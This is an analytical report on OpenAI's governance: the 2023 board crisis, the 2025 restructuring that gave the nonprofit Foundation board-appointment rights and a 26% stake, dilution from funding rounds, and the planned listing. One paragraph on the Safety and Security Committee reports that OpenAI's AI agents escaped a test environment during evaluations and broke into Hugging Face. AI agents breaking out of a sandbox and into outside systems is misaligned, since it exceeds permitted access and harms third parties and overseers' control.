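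The directors also had specific complaints they could have published. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example from winter 2022, when Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Altman testified there had been "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board. Employees might have sided with him anyway, but they had only a vague statement to judge by. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup".

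Some of the secrecy is easier to defend. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The outside directors depended on management for information and often didn't get it. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley had thought the nonprofit structure would resist investor pressure, but it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman told her. The board couldn't easily question staff about Altman without alerting him, but it could have drafted a fuller statement and lined up a committed successor in secret.

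Better communication might not have saved the dismissal. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anybody else at the company, since they had supplied most of it, yet both signed the letter demanding that the board resign. They were afraid of what would happen to the company without him. Murati told the court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

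But both signed after the revolt had begun, so we can't tell from their signatures whether a well-explained dismissal would have set off a revolt of the same size. Most plausibly, poor preparation helped turn the staff against the board, and Microsoft's offer then gave the staff enough leverage to win. It is also uncertain how many of them would have left, because the directors gave way before the threat was tested. Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than resigning, and Toner later claimed that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

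### Control rights when staff can leave

The nonprofit kept the same legal powers over the business after the crisis, but different people exercised them. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* noted that the old board had included academics and researchers, while the new directors had extensive backgrounds in business and technology. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience. A protective provision would not have prevented this change, because the old board agreed to it.

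A control right therefore seems to protect a mission holder much better against being outvoted than against people who can take their work elsewhere. Its strength depends partly on how hard it is for those people to leave. If OpenAI had bought its computing power from several suppliers and licensed its technology less widely, its employees would have found it harder to move as a group, and the board might have held out.

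One episode can't show how often a board in this position would lose. Dismissing a popular chief executive just before a large share sale is an unusually hard test of a control right. A decision to delay a product or turn down a contract might have upset far fewer people. The case is also weak evidence on whether an ordinary block of shares would have strengthened the board, since the nonprofit's claim was mainly on profits above the caps. Ordinary shares would not have stopped anyone from leaving, and they would have lost value if people had left, so the directors might have yielded sooner. OpenAI gave its nonprofit ordinary equity only in 2025, when it replaced the capped-profit structure.

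## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: a 26% stake and a separate right to appoint the board

OpenAI's first plan for replacing the capped-profit structure would have left its nonprofit with shares but no control over the business. The version that took effect ten months later, on October 28, 2025, gave the nonprofit both shares and the right to appoint the company's whole board. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its direct management of the business and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps.

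### From the December 2024 plan to the final deal

OpenAI announced the first plan on December 27, 2024. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit's remaining power under this plan as that of a minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation and 9% of the one it was then negotiating.

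The nonprofit could not make this change freely because two attorneys general had authority over it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, when the plan was known only from news reports. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been investigating for a year and a half by the time of the final deal, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

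Critics also organized, and in April 2025 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, not to build it. AGI means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. According to the letter, control over how the company builds AGI directly serves that purpose, so the directors would breach their duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries by giving it up.

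On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days later, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to deliberation by the nonprofit's board, consultation with civic leaders and talks with both attorneys general. Jennings's office credited its own and Bonta's "engagement and prompting." OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since the Financial Times had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile bid from Elon Musk.

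The May version did not settle what duty those directors would have to the mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the mission would not be their overriding duty unless the new company's certificate of incorporation made it so. The attorneys general negotiated over this and other terms until the autumn. California signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day, and the deal closed. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents.

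At closing, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and everyone else 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* values Microsoft's stake at $135 billion, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The deal also extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models through 2032. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, although Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff had been believable because Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's models and supplied its computing power. The restructuring extended that license but made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

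### What OpenAI Class N carries

Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares. The memorandum sets no expiry date or minimum economic stake for this power. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares. Because the power covers every seat, the company can't weaken it by enlarging the board.

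The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain acts.

| Act by OpenAI Group | When the Foundation must consent |
|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that startup charters generally use for a takeover or a merger that hands control to new owners |
| Sale of assets | Any sale of assets that are material to the company and its subsidiaries as a whole |
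| New voting stock | Any new share that votes on the election of directors, and any change that gives existing shares such a vote, with an exception for some Class B stock |
| More OpenAI Class N shares | Always |
| Change to the stated mission | Any change to the charter's article on public benefit |
| Other changes to the charter or bylaws | Changes that hurt the OpenAI Class N holder disproportionately, including changes made through a merger |
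| Change to the corporate governance guidelines | Always |

This list blocks most ways of getting around a special share. The consent right over charter changes includes those made "by way of merger or otherwise", which is close to the winning wording in the *Avatex* case. If OpenAI Group tried to merge into a subsidiary that had no OpenAI Class N stock, the Foundation could refuse. The *Avatex* wording is weak against a cash takeover, but the Foundation's right to approve a sale of the company would cover one. The test for asset sales is also stricter than Delaware's default, which applies only when a company sells substantially all of its assets.

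OpenAI Group can still issue a great deal of stock. Its charter authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. New shares dilute the Foundation's economic stake, but apart from the Class B exception, they cannot carry a vote in director elections unless the Foundation agrees.

A few gaps remain. The word "disproportionately" may exclude a charter amendment that affects every stockholder alike, such as one that makes it harder for any board to dismiss the chief executive. The list does not name conversions, and the Delaware rule that extends older merger restrictions to conversions does not apply to a company incorporated in 2025. The list also omits contracts with investors under § 122(18), so the company could promise an investor a veto over some decisions without asking the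 Foundation. However, OpenAI Group's board would first have to approve any of these acts, and the Foundation could replace directors it expected to agree to them.

### Who can remove a director

Both attorneys general describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement attributes this difference to Article V of the company's charter, which also lets a two-thirds vote of the stockholders remove a director. Stockholders other than the Foundation may not, however, remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The charter thus gives the other stockholders more power than they would have under Delaware's default rule on removal. OpenAI's statement that the Foundation can replace directors at any time is accurate but omits the stockholders' power to remove them.

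Holders of the company's ordinary voting stock, Class A and Class B, cannot appoint directors and seem able only to vote on removing them. The California memorandum supports this reading for Class B. It requires consent for new shares "entitled to vote on the election of directors" but exempts some issues of Class B, an exemption that would be unnecessary if Class B had no vote concerning directors. Since the Foundation makes all the appointments, that vote is most plausibly on removal. The memorandum doesn't mention Class A, and Not For Private Gain refers to the shareholders without distinguishing the classes.

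The removal power is hard to use. If every share has one vote and removal takes two thirds of all shares, the Foundation holds 26% of the votes and the other stockholders hold 74%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the other stockholders' votes would have to favor it. Even if Microsoft voted its 27% for removal, about 84% of the shares held by employees and other investors would also have to favor it. But the Foundation's 26% is less than the one third it would need to block a removal alone, and dilution would make removal easier. If its stake fell to 16%, about 79% of the other votes would be enough.

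The Foundation's economic stake therefore contributes to its control of OpenAI, because it helps protect the directors whom the Foundation appoints through its special shares. Losing a removal vote would also have limited consequences. On a board of nine, the other stockholders could remove at most three directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements, so the stockholders could not install their own candidates this way. They could, however, remove a director for putting the mission ahead of their returns, which would warn the remaining directors against doing the same.

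The restructuring also changed who can dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. The new bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the company's nonemployee directors. There are eight, so dismissing him takes six votes and any three directors can block it.

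Under the new rule, the 2023 board could still have dismissed Altman, because all three of its nonemployee directors voted to do so. The rule would matter more on a larger and more divided board. If a majority of the Foundation's directors wanted a new chief executive, they could still get one by first replacing the company directors who disagreed. That would take longer and be more visible than signing a single document, as the board did in 2023, and would give staff and investors more time to organize.

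### The attorneys general's conditions

PBC law requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. At the attorneys general's insistence, OpenAI Group's charter imposes a much stricter duty for "safety and security issues", on which directors must consider only the mission.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A year earlier, the group had regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. The directors may be free to weigh profit when deciding which laws to oppose, though such a decision could affect the mission as much as the release of a model.

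The Foundation also kept a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases its models. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right of approval. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

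Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is some evidence against this. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model without meeting resistance, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. The names of the models and the lengths of the delays aren't public, so the testimony shows that the committee uses its power but not that it would stop a release the company badly wanted.

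A harder case came that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during internal evaluations, before any decision about release. The committee's power to halt work extends to development, but it can use that power only if it knows of a problem. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff. It is also not public whether anyone at the company told them about the warning signs, which went back to May. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation.

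None of the main conditions has an end date. The California memorandum lasts until OpenAI and the state's attorney general agree in writing to end it, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The mission-only rule is also in the charter's article on public benefit, which the company cannot change without the Foundation's consent. The committee's detailed powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing them, and under the memorandum it must preserve the power to halt releases.

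The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the OpenAI Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but cannot veto it, and would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court to stop it. Still, the notice requirement makes it hard for the Foundation to give up control quietly, which no provision in the company's charter could do if the Foundation wanted to give it up.

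### Whether the nonprofit received a fair price

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the business's equity and was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. It exchanged both for 26% of the equity and a warrant for more shares. The old and new stakes are hard to compare because the old one would have paid little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable, after which the nonprofit would have received nearly all further profits.

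A simplified calculation compares what the nonprofit would receive under the old and new structures. Let V be the total that the company eventually pays to all its owners, and let K be the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. Leaving aside the 2% stake, the warrant and later dilution, the nonprofit would have received V − K under the old structure, or nothing if V was less than K. Under the new one it receives 0.26 × V. The two amounts are equal when V − K = 0.26 × V, so V = K / 0.74, or about 1.35 times K. The table uses an invented K of $1 trillion.

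| Total paid to all owners (V) | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the last two rows are reasonably likely, the nonprofit gave up far more than it got. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the transfer of value in the hundreds of billions of dollars and called it potentially the largest theft in human history. Not For Private Gain more cautiously describes it as unlikely that the new stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim. It includes no calculation because OpenAI had disclosed neither the current caps nor the full terms of the warrant.

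OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. The attorneys general also looked at the price. Delaware hired Moelis & Company, the investment bank from the stockholder-agreement case, to analyze the deal. California agreed not to object partly on the basis that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, although it relied on information that OpenAI supplied. The reviews may well have helped the nonprofit, whose stake rose during them from the reported $30 billion to $130 billion. Some of that increase came from the growth in OpenAI's valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose.

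These reviews make it likely that the price was defensible on ordinary assumptions about the company's future. They don't settle the dispute, because outsiders can't check the result without knowing the caps, and because much of the old claim's value depended on outcomes whose probability is hard to estimate. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the new stake lets the Foundation start spending sooner, whereas the right to profits above the caps might have paid nothing for many years. But OpenAI had presented the caps as a way to share the gains if AGI made the company extraordinarily rich, and in that case the nonprofit would now get about a quarter of the money instead of most of it.

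### One group of directors on two boards

When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's reason for the overlap was to avoid "fragmented governance". David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) identifies them as the heads of Nubank and BNY.

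The attorneys general had given the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its own board. About six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. The California memorandum had referred to a "current" director, and OpenAI had expected to move one off the company's board, but Christiano was not already a director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, nevertheless accepts that his appointment met the requirement. It counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The condition sets a minimum number of separate directors, not a proportion, so the Foundation can keep adding people who serve on both boards.

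This composition affects how the Foundation's rights work in practice. Suppose the company's nine-member board approves a sale that also needs the Foundation's consent. If all nine directors vote the same way in both roles, Kolter and Christiano can change the outcome only when the company's board has split 5–4. Their two votes against the sale would then produce a 6–5 refusal. After a 6–3 vote, the Foundation would consent by 6–5 even if both objected. Removing a company director would take six Foundation votes, so at least four directors who sit on both boards would have to vote to remove a colleague.

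The nine directors owe different legal duties on each board, so they should not simply vote the same way on both. The attorneys general require them to take annual training on the difference, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the roles apart. It argued that if most of them ended up loyal to the company, the Foundation's appointment power would mainly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. That would still be control, but it would entrench the directors whether or not they served the mission.

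Some directors also have business ties to the company. OpenAI's website features Nubank and BNY as customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and Adam D'Angelo personally hold equity. Inside Philanthropy lists D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as members of the Safety and Security Committee, and both sit on the company's board. The California memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies.

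How the directors understand their job matters too. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so the remark may be weak evidence of how he would vote on a dangerous model. Still, it suggests he doesn't see overseeing the company as the Foundation's main work.

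Overlap between the boards helps keep the Foundation informed, because directors who sit on both routinely see the company's plans and finances. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders could be as poorly informed as the outside directors were in 2023. But Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as nonvoting observers, so the Foundation could get much of the same information with far fewer directors who vote on both boards.

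## The OpenAI Foundation's stake through new funding and a planned listing

The OpenAI Foundation's economic stake has probably fallen from 26% to about 22% since October 2025. OpenAI has sold a large block of new shares, is trying to sell more, and expects to list on a stock exchange in the first half of 2027. The smaller stake is worth much more than the original one, and the Foundation still appoints the company's whole board.

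### Funding rounds since the restructuring

OpenAI has completed one large funding round since the restructuring and announced it in two steps. On February 27, it announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new cash ("pre-money"). On March 31, OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed with $122 billion in committed capital, which brought the value including the new cash ("post-money") to $852 billion. The $122 billion includes the $110 billion, so adding the two would count most of the dilution twice.

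A second round is still open. In September, OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). A month later it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round, according to Dina's (2026) *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. It then cut its target to at most $20 billion after some investors reduced their allocations. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). On December 2, Pritchard (2026) reported in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that OpenAI had extended the round.

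The table applies the dilution rule from earlier, new stake = s × (1 − f), to these figures. It assumes the Foundation started with exactly 26% and has neither bought nor sold shares.

| Event | New money | Company value afterwards | New shares as a fraction of the company (f) | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, October 2025 | none | about $500 billion | none | 26.0% | $130 billion |
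| Round closed in March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Round still open in December 2026 | $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | 1.6% | 21.9% | $274 billion |

Reports conflict on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new cash. HedgeCo.Net, citing the Financial Times, treats it as post-money, while AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) treats it as pre-money. The Foundation ends up with a 21.9% stake either way. If OpenAI stopped at the $11 billion it had secured by November, the stake would be 22.1%.

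The March round may not have caused all of its dilution yet. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued shares for that $35 billion, it has sold $87 billion of stock at a $730 billion pre-money valuation, and the Foundation held about 23.2% after the round. The listing would then cause the rest of the dilution, assuming Amazon pays the same price per share as the other investors.

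Shares issued to employees or used to buy other companies could slightly reduce the Foundation's stake, unless the original 26% already allowed for them. In June OpenAI also arranged for employees to sell shares at the $852 billion valuation, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*. Selling existing shares creates no new ones, so it doesn't change the Foundation's percentage.

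### Why published figures still give 26%

The 26% figure was still being cited long after the March round. In July 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) described the Foundation as having a 26% stake. OpenAI dates that figure to the closing of its restructuring in October 2025, before the March round. The New York Times still used it in December 2026 when reporting on the Foundation's finances, and it seems to be the latest percentage OpenAI has officially disclosed.

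In February, OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion, based on the company's new valuation. That is more than 24.7% of a $730 billion company, or more than 21.1% once all $122 billion of new shares are issued. The Foundation's stake after the March round, counting Amazon's conditional shares, was therefore probably between 21.1% and 22.3%.

A table of OpenAI's owners that circulated on X in April and looked like a leak gives a higher figure for the Foundation's stake. Parameter reports that the table showed the Foundation with 25.8% and Microsoft with a holding worth about $228 billion, and that someone appears to have compiled it from public information. That would give Microsoft 26.8% of an $852 billion company, almost exactly what it held before the round, but the table also includes Nvidia's new shares. If the Foundation and Microsoft had both kept their percentages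 while new investors received 14%, employees and earlier investors would have absorbed all the dilution, falling from 47% to about 33%. That is very unlikely, because OpenAI describes all holders as owning the same type of stock. The table's compiler probably multiplied the old percentages by the new valuation.

### A smaller percentage of a more valuable company

The calculation keeps the Foundation's number of shares constant, so the value of its stake depends only on the share price. The stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025 and would be worth $274 billion at the price OpenAI is now asking, about 2.1 times as much. The company's total value would be 2.5 times as high, a larger increase because it also includes the new shares.

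Dilution would be easier to see if the valuation fell. If it returned to October's $500 billion, a 21.9% stake would be worth about $110 billion rather than $130 billion. In the meantime, the company would have received $142 billion from investors and presumably spent much of it on computing power.

During the autumn's negotiations, OpenAI lowered its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. At the lower valuation, a $30 billion round would dilute the Foundation's stake by only about 0.05 percentage points more, but the stake would be worth about $33 billion less. Changes in the share price now matter much more to the Foundation as a grantmaker than the size of the next round.

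The Foundation's accounts give the stake a lower value because they are older. Its first tax filing since the restructuring covers its position on December 31, 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts the New York Times report on the filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to about $26.8 billion of further shares, which gave it more net assets than Harvard or the Gates Foundation. If the equity was still 26% of the company, $140.2 billion implies a total value of about $539 billion, between October's $500 billion and February's $730 billion. All of these values are estimates because OpenAI's shares have no public market price.

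The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 of its assets. This ratio understates its generosity because it had owned the stake for only two months by the end of the year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the eight months to early December and paid out several hundred million dollars.

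### What the warrant could restore

The Foundation's rights to further shares come from its warrant. OpenAI describes this as a right to buy shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level when the warrant expires in 2040, the more equity the Foundation receives. OpenAI calls the possible addition "significant" without defining the word, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

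A simple model fits that description. Let W be the number of shares the warrant covers, K the set price and P the share price at expiry. If P is above K, the right to buy W shares at K is worth W × (P − K). If the company pays that gain in stock instead of asking the Foundation for cash, then

shares received = W × (P − K) / P.

If P is at or below K, the Foundation receives nothing. The next table assumes that K is ten times the October 2025 price, that the Foundation holds 21.9 of every 100 shares when the warrant expires, and that the warrant covers another 10. The figure of 10 is invented, because OpenAI has not published the real one.

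| Share price in 2040, compared with October 2025 | New shares received, per 100 existing shares | Foundation's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0 | 21.9% |
| 10 times | 0 | 21.9% |
| 12 times | 1.7 | 23.2% |
| 15 times | 3.3 | 24.4% |
| 20 times | 5.0 | 25.6% |
| 30 times | 6.7 | 26.8% |

A warrant of this size would undo the dilution so far only if the share price rose more than twentyfold. A twentyfold rise would value OpenAI at nearly $12 trillion, based on the number of shares it would have after the current round.

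The tax filing allows a rough estimate of the warrant's size. Under a standard option-pricing formula, with an interest rate of 4% and share prices that vary by 40% to 60% a year, the right to buy one share in 15 years at ten times today's price is worth about a fifth to a half of a share today. The reported $26.8 billion would then imply a warrant covering between a tenth and a quarter as many shares as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At the upper end, a twentyfold increase in the share price would lift the Foundation's stake to about 29%. The Foundation's appraisers may well have used different assumptions, so the range could be badly off, but it suggests that the warrant is more than a token.

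The tenfold test applies to the share price, not the company's total value. In October 2025, a tenfold share price meant a company worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has since added shares, so after the current round the company would have to be worth about $5.9 trillion for each share to reach ten times its old price. Every future round will raise that figure further.

The share price would need to rise by about 12% a year from the price OpenAI is now asking to reach the threshold by 2040. That is fast for so long a period, though OpenAI's share price has more than doubled in a year. As OpenAI describes the terms, the warrant would pay nothing if the price passed the tenfold threshold in 2035 but was below it at the expiry date.

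The warrant also does not adjust for dilution. Suppose OpenAI kept issuing shares until the Foundation held 12%, while the share price rose sixfold. The Foundation's stake would be worth much more in dollars, but it would have lost more than half of its original percentage, and the warrant would restore none of it. The warrant rewards the Foundation for extreme success, so it partly replaces the old claim on profits above the investors' caps, but it is poorly suited to keeping the stake at any particular level.

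### Selling shares to pay for grants

The Foundation can't give away most of its wealth as it stands. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of its value exists on paper. OpenAI is unlikely to pay large dividends soon because it is still raising billions from investors, so the Foundation will probably have to sell shares to make grants on the scale it has promised.

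OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for work on health and AI resilience. Raising that much would have meant selling 5% of the company at the October 2025 valuation, but would take only 2% at $1.25 trillion. Waiting has therefore reduced the share the Foundation would need to sell, though a fall in the share price would have increased it. The grants so far are too small to affect the Foundation's stake much. Even if it had sold shares at the March valuation to fund the whole $1 billion it approved this year, it would have given up only about 0.1% of the company.

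Critics want the OpenAI Foundation to spend faster. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that $1 billion a year is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, well below the roughly 5% that American law requires private foundations to pay out. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't legally a private foundation. The group argues for faster spending because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and money meant to prepare the world for AGI is presumably most useful before it arrives.

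Spending at that rate would reduce the stake considerably. If the Foundation sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from 21.9% to about 13.1% in ten years, even if OpenAI issued no new shares. If new issues also diluted the stake by 2% a year, it would fall to about 10.7%. The remaining shares could still be worth more than the original block. With no dilution and a share price growing by 10% a year, they would be worth about one and a half times as much after ten years.

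Unlike dilution, selling shares turns part of the Foundation's wealth into cash that doesn't depend on OpenAI's future. But heavy selling by the owner that controls the board might lower the price of its remaining shares, and a public market would make every large sale visible.

Bracy and Aguilar observe that the Foundation could sell all of its equity and still control the board. This is correct for appointments, since OpenAI Class N requires no minimum economic stake, but it leaves out the right to remove directors, which Not For Private Gain's *November Update* describes as non-exclusive. On the earlier assumptions, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes required about 90% of the votes outside the Foundation when it held 26%, and requires about 85% at 21.9%. It would require 77% at 13.1%, and two thirds if the Foundation held no ordinary shares. Each sale therefore slightly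 weakens the Foundation's protection for individual directors without giving anyone else the power to appoint them.

OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% equity stake, which could reduce the Foundation's stake without raising any money. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not clarified where the shares would come from. If OpenAI issued new ones, all owners would be diluted proportionally, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 20.8%. If the Foundation supplied them all, its stake would fall to 16.9% and it would give up about $62 billion at the current asking price, while Microsoft and the other investors would give up nothing. Such a transfer would be hard to reconcile with the Foundation's duty to use its assets for its charitable purpose. Neither version would affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors unless the government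 also asked for a vote on the board.

### The planned listing

OpenAI confidentially filed draft listing papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on June 8, 2026. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's finances before investors see them. OpenAI said publicly that it wanted the option to list soon but might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", Wheatley reported.

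OpenAI has waited longer to go public than many expected. Three weeks after the filing, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described Altman as holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). People close to the current funding round call it a bridge to the listing. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027 and attributes the smaller funding targets to weaker investor interest than the company had expected.

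A listing will probably reduce the Foundation's percentage again, by an amount that depends on how many new shares OpenAI sells. If it raised a hypothetical $60 billion at a pre-money value of $1.25 trillion, the new shares would be 4.6% of the company and the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to about 20.9%. At the older value of $852 billion, the new shares would be 6.6% and the Foundation's stake would fall to about 20.5%. A higher price therefore helps the Foundation, but only by a fraction of a percentage point. If existing owners sold all the shares and the company sold none, the listing would cause no dilution apart from Amazon's conditional investment.

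Ordinary dilution can't affect the Foundation's right to appoint the board. A company usually replaces its certificate of incorporation when it goes public, and OpenAI's new one could reduce the powers of its Class N shares or give public stockholders a vote in director elections. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI would need the Foundation's written consent for either change. The listing therefore threatens the board right only if the Foundation agrees to weaken it. That possibility deserves more attention than the dilution of the Foundation's stake, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also run the company that plans to list.

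In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not amended its charter since the restructuring. It reviewed each of the attorneys general's conditions and rated the Foundation's control through OpenAI Class N as compliant and its consent rights as presumably compliant. It also asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that those powers, and the safety committee's contractual rights, would survive a listing. The group wants any Foundation consent that the listing requires to be published. It is a critic with no legal power over OpenAI, and its request for information threatens neither the Foundation's equity nor its right to elect the board. If OpenAI answers, it would be harder to quietly weaken either one later.

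### Challenges from regulators and courts

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, sent the SEC a letter about OpenAI. According to Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the coalition, the letter urges the SEC to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its governance and what they could cost investors. They want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses them. They say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, and that buyers may not realize the controlling owner must put its mission ahead of the share price. They also worry that the SEC has proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable companies.

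The letter doesn't ask the SEC to take shares or appointment rights from the Foundation. It would affect the Foundation's equity mainly through the share price, since a fuller account of the Foundation's powers might lead investors to pay less, which would increase dilution. Disclosure could also strengthen the Foundation's right to appoint the board, because investors who buy after reading in the prospectus that a charity appoints every director will find it harder to complain later that they weren't informed.

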